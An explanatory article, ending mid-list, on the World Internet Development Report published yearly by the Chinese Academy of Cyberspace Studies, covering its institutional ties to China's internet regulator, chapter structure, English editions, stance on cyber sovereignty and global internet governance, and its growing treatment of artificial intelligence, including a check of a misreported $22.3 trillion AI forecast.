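# The World Internet Development Report of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies

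## Who writes the reports and how they are built

The World Internet Development Report is an annual survey of the internet worldwide. It covers networks, digital technology, online business, government services, media, security, law and the diplomacy over who sets the internet's rules, and it includes a ranking of countries. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (CACS), a research institute under China's internet regulator, compiles it and has released an edition every year since 2017 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. A companion volume, the China Internet Development Report, comes out on the same day. The two reports form the conference's "blue book", a Chinese label for an annual survey by a research body. The tenth pair appeared on 4 November 2026.

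### An institute under the regulator

The first English volume, *World Internet Development Report 2017* (2018), describes its editor, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (CACS), as "directly affiliated to the Cyberspace Administration of China" (CAC) and responsible for supporting planning and policy decisions on cyber and information security. CACS has research institutes for online content, cybersecurity, international cyberspace governance and "informatization", the Chinese policy term for spreading digital technology through the economy and the state.

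The CAC is China's central internet regulator and censor, according to *Cyberspace Administration of China/Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), a profile by the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies. The profile dates the CAC to 2011, when China wanted to tighten its management of the internet. The CAC also does the work of the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The same office, under the name it had before 2018, founded CACS, according to Xie's *China, World 2017 Internet Development reports released* (2017), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN.

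The regulator that employs the authors and the conference that launched their book also shared a leader, Zhuang Rongwen. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, an entry in an online guide to Chinese media, lists him as both head of the CAC and a deputy head of the party's Central Propaganda Department. China Daily (2025) reported that he chaired the World Internet Conference in November 2025.

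The writers' affiliation matters more where the book discusses how states should run the internet, because they work for the Chinese state, which is a party to that debate. It matters less for the many figures that come from outside sources, since readers can check them. For the 2024 edition, for example, CACS took its count of quantum computing companies from a market study by the firm ICV, according to Global Times' *China ranks 2nd in global internet development* (2024).

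The conference first met in 2014, according to Global Times' *Innovative, safe and inclusive growth in cyberspace urged as WIC opens*. The CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government co-hosted the 2021 summit, according to *China Assumes a Leadership Position within the Digital Economy* (2021), a notice from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. On 12 July 2022 the conference became an international organization with headquarters in Beijing. China Daily's (2025) summary of the 2025 blue books lists six founders: GSMA, which represents mobile operators; CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center; CNNIC, which manages the .cn domain; Alibaba; Tencent; and Zhijiang Lab, a research institute. CNCERT and CNNIC have also helped write the blue books.

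### Forerunners, and some vocabulary

CACS had published at Wuzhen before 2017. Xie mentions a *Report on Twenty Years of Chinese Internet Developments*, which the academy released at the second conference in December 2015. A global survey followed a year later, the *Wuzhen Report on World Internet Development 2016* (2016), with the World Internet Conference's name on the cover instead of the academy's. The conference's high-level advisory committee adopted it, and the organizers released it in Chinese and English on 18 November 2016. The short report has a preface, five sections and an outlook, but no country ranking. The sections cover access, online culture, the digital economy, security and international governance.

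The Wuzhen Report uses terms that recur in the later series. *Cyber sovereignty* is the principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders. The committee supported this principle by citing a UN group of governmental experts, which held that state sovereignty applies to what states do with information technology and to their jurisdiction over the infrastructure on their territory. *Multistakeholder governance* means that companies, engineers, civil society and governments run the internet together, rather than states alone. The domain name system works roughly this way. The committee welcomed the US government's decision in 2016 to give up its oversight of the internet's central address records and leave them to the community around ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names.

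A government can hold both ideas for a while, for example by policing websites at home and leaving domain names to engineers. The ideas conflict when a dispute needs a final judge, and the committee did not choose between them on that point. It predicted that "multilateral and multi-parties participation will become the norm", where "multilateral" is the diplomatic term for dealings between states.

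China's official phrase for the international order it proposes is a *community with a shared future in cyberspace*. At the 2015 conference, Xi made five proposals for building it. Translators have also rendered the phrase as a community of "common destiny", "common future" or "destiny", which matters when searching the English texts.

### Ten editions and their contributors

CACS released the first pair of blue books on 4 December 2017. Yang Shuzhen, then its president, told the press conference that the two volumes should present China's perspective through the joint work of many institutions and supply indicators for fields that had none. Yang also promised new versions every year, and the academy has kept that promise. Yang presented the 2019 edition too. *World Internet Conference still shines in 2020* (China Daily, 2020) shows Xia Xueping, then the new head of CACS, holding up the China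 volume in Wuzhen. Xia was still director for the 2023 release, and Wang Jiang was president by November 2024.

No person is named in connection with the two latest editions. The CAC announced the tenth edition in a notice on its WeChat account, which Xinhua's news site (新华网) reprinted as *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026). Like the 2025 summary, the notice ends with an unnamed representative of the academy offering to work with other research bodies and to contribute "wisdom and strength", the same words Yang had used in 2019.

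CACS has always written the reports with other institutions. For 2017, Xie lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, along with the State Information Center, CNNIC and a group of Chinese think tanks. The fullest list is for 2019, when China Daily (2019) named eight co-drafters: CAICT, CNCERT, a second emergency response team for industrial control systems, the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University, Peking University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. The last, a joint venture with the University of Liverpool, is the only one with a foreign parent. A deputy head of the CAC's policy and regulations bureau sat next to the academy's leaders at that year's press conference.

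Zhong (2023) wrote in *China's Vibrant Internet Development Benefits World* that unnamed foreign think tanks and research institutions took part in the 2023 edition. The official notices for 2025 and 2026 list no partners, and the 2026 notice states only that CACS "led" the writing. Outsiders can therefore identify the kinds of institution that contribute to the series, but can hardly tell who drafted a given chapter.

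These books are easy to confuse with other reports, especially two. CNNIC has published its statistical report on China's internet twice a year since 1997, and the 57th issue is *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The National Data Administration (国家数据局) surveys "digital China" in *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025).

### What stays and what changes in the chapters

The world report has kept much the same skeleton for ten years. In the table, a number shows a chapter's place after the overview.

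| Subject | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| History of the internet | 1 | – | – | – | not known |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Information technology | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Digital economy | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Government | 6 | 4 (open data) | 4 | 4 | not known |
| Media | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | not known |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | not known |
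| Law | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | not known |
| International governance | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | not known |
| China's contributions | – | – | – | 9 | not known |
| Chapters, with overview | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The first edition had a history chapter, which the British Library's record of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet development report 2017* (2019) places straight after the overview. CACS dropped it the next year but returned to the subject in 2019 with a chapter marking the internet's fiftieth anniversary and covering its first fifty years. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2018* (2020) added the law chapter, titled "Rule of Law for World Internet", and later editions have kept a chapter on law. The government chapter in the 2018 edition covered only the opening up of official data. By the Publishing House of Electronics Industry's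 *World Internet Development Report 2021* (2023), it covered e-government in general again, and the eight subjects had a fixed order.

The ninth chapter of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' (CACS) *World Internet Development Report 2023* (2025) is titled "China's Contributions to World Internet Development". It is an odd inclusion in the volume about the world, since China already has a volume to itself. Zhong's account of the release suggests that the emphasis that year was on Chinese cooperation in online education and Chinese experience of reducing poverty by digital means, shared through bodies such as Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation. CACS also looked more closely at developing countries. In 15 of the 21 it analyzed, internet use grew faster than the average for selected developed countries, which Zhong credits partly to their partnership in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's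 overseas infrastructure program. The figures do not establish this, because countries that start from a low level tend to grow faster anyway, and Zhong offers no comparison with developing countries outside the program.

Only part of the 2026 chapter list is known. 华龙网's *在乌镇，遇未来｜《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), a report by a Chongqing news site, puts the world volume at nine chapters and about 110,000 Chinese characters, which might come to 70,000 words in English. The China volume has ten chapters and about 120,000 characters. The CAC's notice lists the overview and the chapters on infrastructure, information technology and the digital economy, followed by "and so on". It calls the overview a chapter. If the count of nine includes it, eight subjects remain, as in 2021, and the separate chapter on China's contributions has probably been dropped. The 2025 summary also suggests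 this, since it covers only the same eight subjects. Artificial intelligence, which the CAC presents as a main theme of the 2026 volume, has no chapter of its own in any of the four complete chapter lists.

The overview is a good place to start because it holds the country index and the forecasts. In the 2021 edition, it reviews the year field by field, then presents the index and profiles of nine countries, including the United States, China, Vietnam and Kenya, and ends with five trends for the future. The heading of each trend pairs an observation with a demand, such as growing militarization with the need for an orderly cyberspace. The 2026 overview also moves from the general situation to the main countries and regions, and then to the outlook.

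Chapter titles in the world report are mostly neutral labels, but the China report at first used titles that stated conclusions. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *China Internet Development Report 2017* (2018) has chapters called "Breakthroughs have been made in Information Technology" and "Clean Cyberspace".

### The English editions

| Edition | Release in Wuzhen | English edition | Delay |
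|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 December 2017 | Springer, September 2018 | 9 months |
| 2018 | 8 November 2018 | Springer, 2020 | over a year |
| 2019 | 20 October 2019 | Springer, April 2021 | 18 months |
| 2020 | 23 November 2020 | unclear | – |
| 2021 | September 2021 | Springer, 2023 | over a year |
| 2022 | 9 November 2022 | Springer, September 2023 | 10 months |
| 2023 | 8 November 2023 | Sciendo, February 2025 | 15 months |
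| 2024 | 21 November 2024 | none known | – |
| 2025 | 8 November 2025 | none known | – |
| 2026 | 4 November 2026 | none known | – |

The German-based academic publisher Springer and the Publishing House of Electronics Industry in Beijing jointly published the English editions up to the 2022 volume. Some library catalogs list the books under the Beijing publisher instead of CACS, which makes them harder to find. The year on the title page can also be misleading. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2022* (2024) is officially dated 2024, but a German library database records online access from 4 September 2023. The 2020 world report is the only one that may not have an English edition, although its companion volume, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *China Internet Development Report 2020* (2023), does.

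With the 2023 edition, the series moved to Sciendo, another academic publisher. The English is sometimes very literal. For example, the blurb for Sciendo's *World Internet Development Report 2023* (2025) contains the words "the Russian-Ukrainian conflict is filled with smoke". The exact English wording of such a text would be a poor basis for an argument about Chinese policy.

As of December 2026, no English edition of the 2024, 2025 or 2026 volume is known. The usual translation delays could explain this for the 2025 and 2026 volumes. But the 2024 volume came out more than two years ago, and no earlier translation for which the exact dates are known took longer than 18 months.

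Little of the series is free. Sciendo charges for all but the front matter of the 2023 book, and Springer charges for its editions too. After the first release, the World Internet Conference posted the complete overviews of both 2017 reports on its website. The full Wuzhen Report of 2016 is also free.

A reader of English with access to a good library can read six editions of the world report in full (2017, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023). For the three newest, only official summaries and press reports are available, and they give little detail. The articles on the 2026 release by 华龙网 and by 李 (2026), whose piece for the Zhejiang Daily is titled *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局*, give internet statistics only for China. Their only figures about the world report itself are that it has nine chapters and 110,000 characters. Such articles are good evidence of what CACS and the CAC wanted to emphasize at the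 release, but a subject they omit may still be in the book.

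## What the reports say about global cyberspace governance

The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *International Cyberspace Governance* (2019), from the 2017 edition, is the first of the world report's chapters on international governance. Its abstract and notes are available, which is more text than is available for the other chapters on the subject.

### The 2017 chapter and its sources

In the abstract, CACS argues that nobody can handle the effects of a borderless internet alone. It calls the "antagonism" between multistakeholder governance and "multilateralism" the main thread of the subject, but thinks the two models have begun to merge. Governments disagree about principles, the digital economy and the militarization of cyberspace, but according to CACS they all want a complete set of rules. The UN, its telecommunications agency ITU, and ICANN have different roles. China prefers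 "multilateral cyberspace governance involving different participants", which seems to mean that states negotiate and others contribute.

CACS also describes China as an active promoter of reform, and a community with a shared future as "the common direction of responsible actors' effort". The last claim is hard to test, unlike the claim that governments disagree about militarization, because any government that rejects the proposal would not count as "responsible".

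Of the 54 notes, eight cite documents from the US government or Congress, and seven cite Chinese official texts or speeches by Xi. Five of the American documents concern national strategy or the military, including Donald Trump's statement of August 2017 on raising the status of Cyber Command. The other three concern internet governance, mainly the handover of the domain name system. Other notes cite Microsoft's proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention", the *Tallinn Manual* on how international law applies to cyber operations, and the American political scientist Joseph Nye. They also cite India's 2011 proposal for a UN committee on internet policy and its 2015 declaration of support for the multistakeholder model. A plain statement of Chinese policy would not have needed most of these sources, though the notes don't show how fairly they were treated.

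The 2018 chapter, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *International Cyberspace Governance* (2020), has a two-sentence abstract that takes no side. CACS was blunter in that year's companion volume, *China Internet Development Report 2018* (2020). Headings in its governance chapter call respect for cyber sovereignty "the Solid Foundation for International Cooperation" and the shared-future community "An Irresistible Trend". In the foreword, CACS names Xi's thoughts on "cyber power" as its theoretical basis.

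On the publisher's pages for the 2017 and 2018 editions of the world volume, the first selling point is that the book "comprehensively illustrates" Xi Jinping's ideas on cyberspace governance. The page for the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2019* (2021) omits this line and instead advertises a vision of the shared-future community. Publishers often write such pages with an editor's help, so the change may reflect Springer's preferences as much as the academy's.

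### How close the reports are to official policy

Xi put forward four principles alongside the five proposals of 2015, according to a conference text on a China Daily (2021) site. The fullest official account of the shared-future community is *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2022), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office. The white paper's basic principles are respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order.

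Some of the white paper's ten proposals are quite specific. The government wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governance. It supports a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty against terrorism online. It also wants a guarantee that one country's legal demands can never endanger another's top-level domain, such as .cn. Elsewhere in the paper, it supports reforming ICANN to give developing countries more representation.

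Parts of the world report repeat this policy almost word for word. The State Council Information Office complained of "unbalanced development, unsound regulation, and unreasonable order". In the publisher's description of the 2023 edition, CACS lists "unbalanced development, unsound rules and irrational order". Both probably drew on the same official phrases, and the small differences may come from the translators. That edition's extra chapter, on China's contributions to the world's internet, also has a title similar to that of the white paper's third part, on China's contribution to the shared-future community.

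The government also borrows from the reports. In that third part, it counts the two blue books among China's contributions and says they "present facts, experiences, and guidance for global internet development". The official summary of the 2019 edition, on a China Daily (2019) site, had already described them in almost the same words.

The Chinese government accuses the United States by name of continuous cyber attacks and theft, and unnamed countries of "cyber-hegemonism", but no available abstract, heading or summary of a world report contains such an accusation. The 2021 headings describe the United States as the country that "continues to take the lead" in overall internet strength. The full chapters may well be harsher, since accusations are less likely to appear in headings.

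The white paper and the world report also differ in coverage. The white paper's statistics are almost all about China, such as the country's 1.05 billion internet users and 1.85 million 5G towers. In the world report, CACS profiles other countries and follows their rule-making. In the abstract of the 2022 overview, for instance, it credits "various countries" with remarkable achievements in governing cross-border data, platforms and cybersecurity. The white paper is free and clearer on China's own position, while the books are more useful for learning how a Chinese state institute sees other countries.

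### Did the tone harden?

The wording on governance became darker after the first editions, at least on the surface.

| Edition | Kind of text | Description of governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Chapter abstract | Rival models begin to merge; all want rules |
| 2018 | Chapter abstract | Growing international concern; need for a cooperative cyberspace |
| 2019 | Official summary | Risks call for more communication and consensus |
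| 2020 | Library record | "Changes unseen in a century"; hope for a shared community |
| 2021 | Overview headings | "Fierce" competition over digital rules; militarization; a growing "trust deficit" |
| 2022 | Overview headings | Competition and confrontation; more influence for non-state actors |
| 2023 | Publisher's description | War in Ukraine; "irrational order"; peace still "the theme of the times" |
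| 2025 | Official summary | Cooperation and competition over rules; militarization |
| 2026 | Official summary | A "new stage" for the shared-future community; a race for the initiative in AI |

The entry for 2020 comes from the catalog record of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World internet development report 2020* (2022). Springer published that edition in English, so the translations run without a gap from 2017 to 2023.

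The table exaggerates the change because it compares abstracts, which have room for both sides of a dispute, with headings, which have room for only one claim. CACS had also listed militarization among the disagreements in 2017, so the subject was not new in 2021.

A fairer comparison, between texts of the same kind, shows that the description of cyberspace governance got darker. The official summary of 2019 describes cyberspace as "the common home of humankind" and mentions no arms race or rivalry. The summary of 2025, published by China Daily (2025), mentions both militarization and competition over standards. The overview headings of 2021 include a "trust deficit", while those in the 2022 edition drop it and add "confrontation". The companion China report changed early. In the abstract of its governance chapter for 2019, *International Governance, Exchange and Cooperation in Cyberspace*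 (2021), the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies writes that "unilateralism and protectionism are spreading" and that governance "has entered the deep water", a Chinese idiom for the hard part of a reform.

Much of this followed events, and the "trust deficit" of 2021 was a fairly ordinary observation. *Internet Governance Outlook 2021* (2021), published on the internet industry website CircleID, summed up 2020 as a year of "My country first", with new barriers, growing mistrust and more cyberattacks. DENIC, which operates Germany's .de domain, noted in *Q2/2021* (2021) that security had replaced the management of domain names as the main concern. Its *Q3/2021* (2021) reported louder calls for state regulation, in Western democracies too, during the quarter in which CACS released its 2021 edition. In *系统性困境与方向选择* (2023), Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao of Fudan University similarly blame the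 slowdown in global governance on bloc-building, fragmentation and the treatment of every issue as a security issue.

The 2017 edition fits events less well. A UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity had failed that June, and in January 2018 a commentator on CircleID (2018) saw the "cyber-superpowers" losing the will to make joint arrangements. Yet CACS wrote that governance mechanisms kept improving and that the rival models were converging. The edition's notes go up to September 2017, so CACS had time to take the failure into account. The first edition would have been gloomier if it had simply followed events. The later change of tone thus came partly from dropping optimism that was doubtful from the start.

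The 2022 heading about non-state actors is also hard to explain by events alone. The registry DENIC reported in *Q2/2022* (2022) that engineers and civil society had lost considerable influence and that even the big internet companies were finding it harder to escape regulation. CACS saw non-state influence growing in the same year. It may have had other actors in mind, such as companies and hackers in the war in Ukraine, but the heading does not specify any.

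The remedy has hardly changed. In 2017, 2019 and 2026, it is a community with a shared future, which states build by consulting each other. The official 2025 summary opens by marking ten years since Xi's proposal and credits China with bringing the community "into a new stage". The CAC's notice on the 2026 edition lists progress on the community first among the book's features. It credits international organizations and the main countries with together bringing the community to a "new stage", but gives no example. This prominence is not new, since the 2019 summary also introduced the world report as a blueprint for the shared community.

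Older grievances still appear alongside the positive statements. In April 2026, the World Internet Conference (2026) published a separate study of global inequality in AI. It describes most developing countries as "rule-takers" in a system whose agenda developed countries set.

### The dispute over cyber sovereignty

The fullest English statement of the case for cyber sovereignty is Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), which the university launched with two Chinese research institutes. An expanded third version, *网络主权：理论与实践（3.0版）* (2021), lists ten experts, including Cai and one foreigner, Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield.

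Wuhan University and its partners define cyber sovereignty as a state's "supremacy and independence" over the infrastructure, behavior, data and information in its territory. The state may choose its own model of governance, take an equal part in making international rules, pass and enforce laws, and defend its networks. In return, it must stay out of other countries' critical systems and internal affairs, and must not knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. It must also protect users' lawful rights and promote openness while ensuring order and security.

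Supporters of cyber sovereignty rely heavily on precedent. In 2003, governments at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society declared that authority over public policy for the internet is "the sovereign right of States". Supporters also cite the UN's governmental experts, as the Wuzhen Report did. They add that all governments, including democratic ones, assert this authority in practice. The European Union applies its data protection law to companies abroad and has announced a policy of "technological sovereignty". Supporters also argue that sovereignty is fair, because if all states count equally, a country with the best technology cannot use it to run the affairs of weaker ones.

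These arguments show that states have authority online, which few critics would deny, but not how far that authority extends. Wuhan University and its partners condemn "long-arm jurisdiction" by other countries, but they also claim that a state has jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" with it. They leave the question of which connections are substantial to general principles of international law.

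Critics appeal to the same UN summit process. The commentator on CircleID notes that the summit's definition of internet governance is based on "sharing", and argues that "America First" and Chinese cyber sovereignty both abandon this idea by viewing the internet from a national perspective. Supporters reply that sovereignty comes with duties and does not allow countries to "act at will".

Defenders of multistakeholder governance also argue that governments cannot secure the network without the companies and engineers who run most of it. Estonia's president Kersti Kaljulaid told the UN General Assembly in September 2021 that "we cannot go down this road without bringing companies and civil society along" (HCSS, *Cyberstability Paper Series*, 2021). In headings in its report (Chatham House, 2016), the Global Commission on Internet Governance warned that governments that tamper with infrastructure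 can cause harm beyond their own policy aims, and recommended "distributed governance" to keep the network open and stable.

The Chinese government can answer that it has never excluded these groups. Its white paper lists companies, technical communities, social organizations and individual citizens as participants. But like the Wuzhen Report, the white paper does not specify who makes the final decisions. *Technological Innovation and Internet Governance Rules* (2018), a summary by the UN's Internet Governance Forum of one of its sessions, reports that speakers wanted governments to become "more and more dominant" and that many attendees praised the two new blue books.

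The human rights objection is more serious. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political freedom, warned in 2022 that authoritarian states were trying to spread "their model of digital control". The French institute Ifri's *Cyberspace Governance in China* (2022) describes China's system of cyberspace governance as the most comprehensive in the world. Wuhan University and its partners count restricting information that would "undermine social interests" among the normal activities of a state, and cite a Vietnamese law that bans "distorting historical facts" online as an example of sovereignty. Combined with a duty not to interfere, sovereignty of this kind would protect a censor from foreign criticism.

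A speaker at a 2021 forum event, transcribed in IGF's *Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021), replied that Western scholars of the Chinese model concentrate on control and neglect how the state has used technology to develop the economy. This is a fair complaint about the research, but it does not answer the objection, because a government can promote online business and censor its citizens at the same time.

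Finally, critics fear that sovereignty will break up the internet. Supporters deny wanting to seal off or split cyberspace, though one of their examples is a 2019 Russian law designed to keep the country's network running when it cannot reach servers abroad. For China, the evidence partly supports the denial. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Nanni found that Chinese actors became influential inside the multistakeholder bodies, while the government imposed its controls at home and did not build a separate internet. The government had a practical reason not to build one, since Chinese companies and institutions benefit from a global network. But what users can see and do on that network increasingly depends on the country they are in, which DENIC described in 2022 as a "splinternet" at the level of applications.

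## What the reports say about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has appeared in the world report since the first edition, but for years it was one item in a list of new technologies. By 2026, the CAC's notice on the tenth edition listed "new changes in all fields" in the age of AI as one of the book's three main features, after the shared-future community and the profiles of countries and regions. AI became prominent in published accounts of the world report only in 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

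### AI in each edition

In 2017, CACS wrote that new technologies "such as artificial intelligence" had become the latest arena for global competition in science and technology, according to Yicai Global (2017). CACS mentioned AI as an example and focused more on the digital economy, which it called a new source of growth for all countries, and on the spread of the internet from people to things.

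CACS took a more technical view in the 2018 edition. The abstract of its technology chapter, *World Network Information Technology Development* (2020), describes information technology as moving "from digitalization and networking to intelligence". "Intelligence" probably translates 智能化, "making intelligent", which in Chinese policy writing usually means adding AI to something. One of the chapter's notes concerns the many software frameworks developers use to build AI models and the many chips that run them. A model built in one framework may not work in another, and engineers have to adapt each framework to each kind of chip. With five frameworks and ten chips, there are fifty pairings to handle. The neighboring notes cover experiments in financial technology and the production of F-35 fighter jets. *More than half of world's population is online* (Gong, 2018), a CGTN report on the release,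 led with the number of people online.

The evidence for 2019 and 2020 is thin. The official summary of the 2019 edition, published by China Daily, lists eight fields without naming AI, which presumably came under "network information technology". The publisher's summary of the 2020 edition, in a library's catalog record, focuses on the pandemic. *China takes big internet strides* (Wang, 2020), a China Daily article on that year's release, covers 5G, livestreaming and online education, but mentions AI only in a photo caption about an orchestra that the telecom company ZTE had set up at the conference. According to the State Council of China (2020), the companion volume, the China report for 2020, stated that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications for the first time.

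In the 2021 edition, AI comes up mainly in connection with regulation. No heading in the overview mentions it by name, but one refers to a "consensus on technology governance" and another to intensifying "algorithmic regulation". The second heading is about internet media, so it probably refers to regulating the algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see.

The 2022 edition, published three weeks before ChatGPT's release, is the first to name AI in its headings. In the overview, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies writes that the "use case of AI technology broadens" and warns that new technologies cause new problems, without specifying which technologies. The technology chapter puts AI and quantum information together in a section on "cutting-edge technologies", and the metaverse under a later heading.

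The 2023 edition was therefore the first that could take ChatGPT into account. But in the publisher's description, CACS credits "digital technology" with redrawing the global map of innovation and does not mention AI. CGTN (2023) led its coverage of the release with the growth of internet use in less developed countries. The report is a 296-page survey of that year's internet, so CACS probably covered generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, in the technology chapter. It probably did not think the subject important enough for the description.

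AI became much more prominent in 2024, when CACS treated it as the leading field of global competition and compared the American and Chinese industries. The official summary of 2025, again from China Daily, covers the usual eight fields and mentions AI or "intelligence" in four of them. It says that infrastructure is evolving toward intelligence, AI is driving growth in the digital economy, the media are changing how they produce content, and cybersecurity shows "both militarization and intelligence". In the last phrase, "intelligence" probably translates 智能化 again and means that attackers and defenders now use AI, rather than referring to espionage.

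For 2026, the CAC says the "new changes" are that the main countries are putting AI into their national strategies, speeding up research and industrial use, and writing rules to seize the initiative. This is close to the "arena" of 2017, except that governments now compete over rules as well as technology. State television added that, according to the world report, AI is moving from quantitative to qualitative change, entering the physical world and broadening scientific research.

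The China report gives more examples of the changes. According to Guangming Online's *这部蓝皮书，透视中国互联网发展历程* (2026), generative tools have made cultural works easier to create, and museums are installing interactive AI. Xinhua's *世界互联网大会蓝皮书：中国智能经济新形态加速崛起* (2026) reports that CACS, in the same volume, calls AI a strategic technology that will lead the future and an important force for human well-being.

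The official summaries are comparable texts. The 2019 summary does not mention AI, the 2025 summary mentions it in half the fields, and the 2026 summary presents it as a main feature of the whole book. CACS and the CAC have therefore given AI more emphasis in how they present the book, but the summaries do not show how many of its pages are about AI.

### The United States and China in 2024

In the 2024 edition, CACS put the United States and China ahead of all other countries in AI innovation, Global Times reported. CACS found that American companies lead in developing, funding and commercializing the top large models, while Chinese companies "continue to forge advantages" in innovation potential and market applications.

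The first half of this comparison is more convincing. A Chinese state research institute has little reason to exaggerate an American lead, and outsiders can check investment, sales and model performance. "Innovation potential" is much harder to check, because it concerns what companies might do later. Global Times does not explain how CACS measured it.

Patents may be part of the answer. The same article cites WIPO figures that rank China first in the world, with more than 38,000 generative AI patent applications from 2014 to 2023. But the number of applications does not show whether the inventions work or whether anyone uses them. By the academy's own account, American companies took the lead in the best models during the same decade, so patents were evidently a poor guide to who would build them.

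The claim about market applications is easier to support. The China report for 2026 values the country's market for company AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) at 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, or roughly $3 billion. It values the market for "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines, at about 915 billion yuan, up 20.4% in a year. That is more than 40 times the size of the agent market, which suggests a broad definition of "embodied", but the press reports on the release do not include the definition.

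According to the China report, AI models in China processed an average of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. This comes to about 100,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people, far more than they could read, so much of the traffic must come from software working in the background.

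These figures show fast growth in China but not an advantage over American companies, because the accounts of the release give no American figures for comparison. The official summaries of 2025 and 2026 do not compare the two countries' AI industries either, so the judgment of November 2024 is the latest known comparison in the series.

### The $22.3 trillion forecast

The 2026 world report predicts that AI will contribute $22.3 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or 3.7% of global GDP in that year, according to *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026) from the state broadcaster CCTV News.

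The two figures cannot both be for the same year. If $22.3 trillion were 3.7% of world output, world output would be about $603 trillion. A realistic figure for 2030 is around $140 trillion.

CCTV News does not name a source for the forecast, but it very likely comes from IDC, an American market research company. On 1 April 2025, IDC (2025) predicted a "global cumulative impact of $22.3 trillion by 2030, representing approximately 3.7%" of global GDP, and both numbers match those CCTV News reported. CCTV News leaves out the word "cumulative", which means that IDC added up the effects of several years.

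IDC's sentence is confusing because it seems to express a total for several years as a share of one year's output. A page advertising an IDC e-book is a little clearer and ties the 3.7% to 2030. The clearest source is IDC's previous version of the forecast, *Artificial Intelligence Will Contribute $19.9 Trillion to the Global Economy* (2024), which predicted a cumulative $19.9 trillion "through 2030" and, separately, a share of 3.5% of global GDP "in 2030". Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024) gives the contribution in 2030 alone as $4.9 trillion. Dividing this by 3.5% gives a realistic world output of $140 trillion.

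| Forecast | Total up to 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 | Amount in 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, September 2024 | $19.9 trillion | 3.5% | $4.9 trillion |
| IDC, April 2025 | $22.3 trillion | 3.7% | about $5.2 trillion (calculated) |
| 2026 world report, as told by CCTV News | not given | 3.7% | $22.3 trillion |

The calculated amount assumes the same world output of $140 trillion.

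A rough check confirms that the larger numbers are totals over several years. According to Axios, IDC put AI's contribution in 2024 at just under $1.2 trillion. If it grew to $4.9 trillion in 2030 by the same percentage every year, the total for the seven years would be about $19 trillion, or about $21 trillion if it grew by the same dollar amount every year. IDC's $19.9 trillion lies between the two.

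The forecast should be that AI will contribute a cumulative $22.3 trillion by 2030, and about 3.7% of world output in 2030 itself. CCTV's version makes the contribution in that year more than four times too large. Either CACS or CCTV could have dropped the word "cumulative", and only checking the Chinese text of the book would settle which.

Even the corrected forecast is closer to a measure of economic activity connected with AI than to an estimate of how much richer AI will make the world. IDC counts three kinds of effect. Direct effects include the income of AI companies and what they spend on chips. Indirect effects include the construction of data centers, the electricity to run them, and the efficiency and extra revenue that other businesses gain from AI. Induced effects come from the spending of people who work in the AI industry or benefit from it. A data center therefore adds to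 the total during construction, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. IDC's 2025 announcement mentions no deduction for what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and Axios noted that the 2024 model left out wider changes in jobs and wages.

The forecast was also 19 months old when CACS released the 2026 edition, a long time in this field.

### The intelligence divide

After the forecast, CCTV News reports a warning from the same book that development is increasingly uneven between regions and that AI has created a new "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟) that widens the digital gap between countries.

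The older term, "digital divide", usually refers to access to the internet and the ability to use it. CACS had already said in the headings of the 2022 edition that this divide was growing. A year later it found internet use rising faster in most of the developing countries it studied than in selected developed ones. Both can be true if poorer countries are catching up in access but falling behind in other ways, such as what people and companies do online. A country with good mobile networks can still lack the computing power, data and trained people to build its own AI systems or adapt foreign ones.

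CCTV News does not relay a definition of the new term. The fullest one from the academy's surroundings is in the World Internet Conference's separate study of AI inequality. Its authors, at Zhejiang University and a digital research institute in Wuzhen, find the intelligence divide more systemic and harder to see than the digital divide, and warn of a "next great divergence" between countries. They divide the problem into six parts:

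- Countries differ in their readiness for AI.
- Companies with more capital adopt AI sooner and take most of the gains.
- A few places hold most of the computing power and other key resources.
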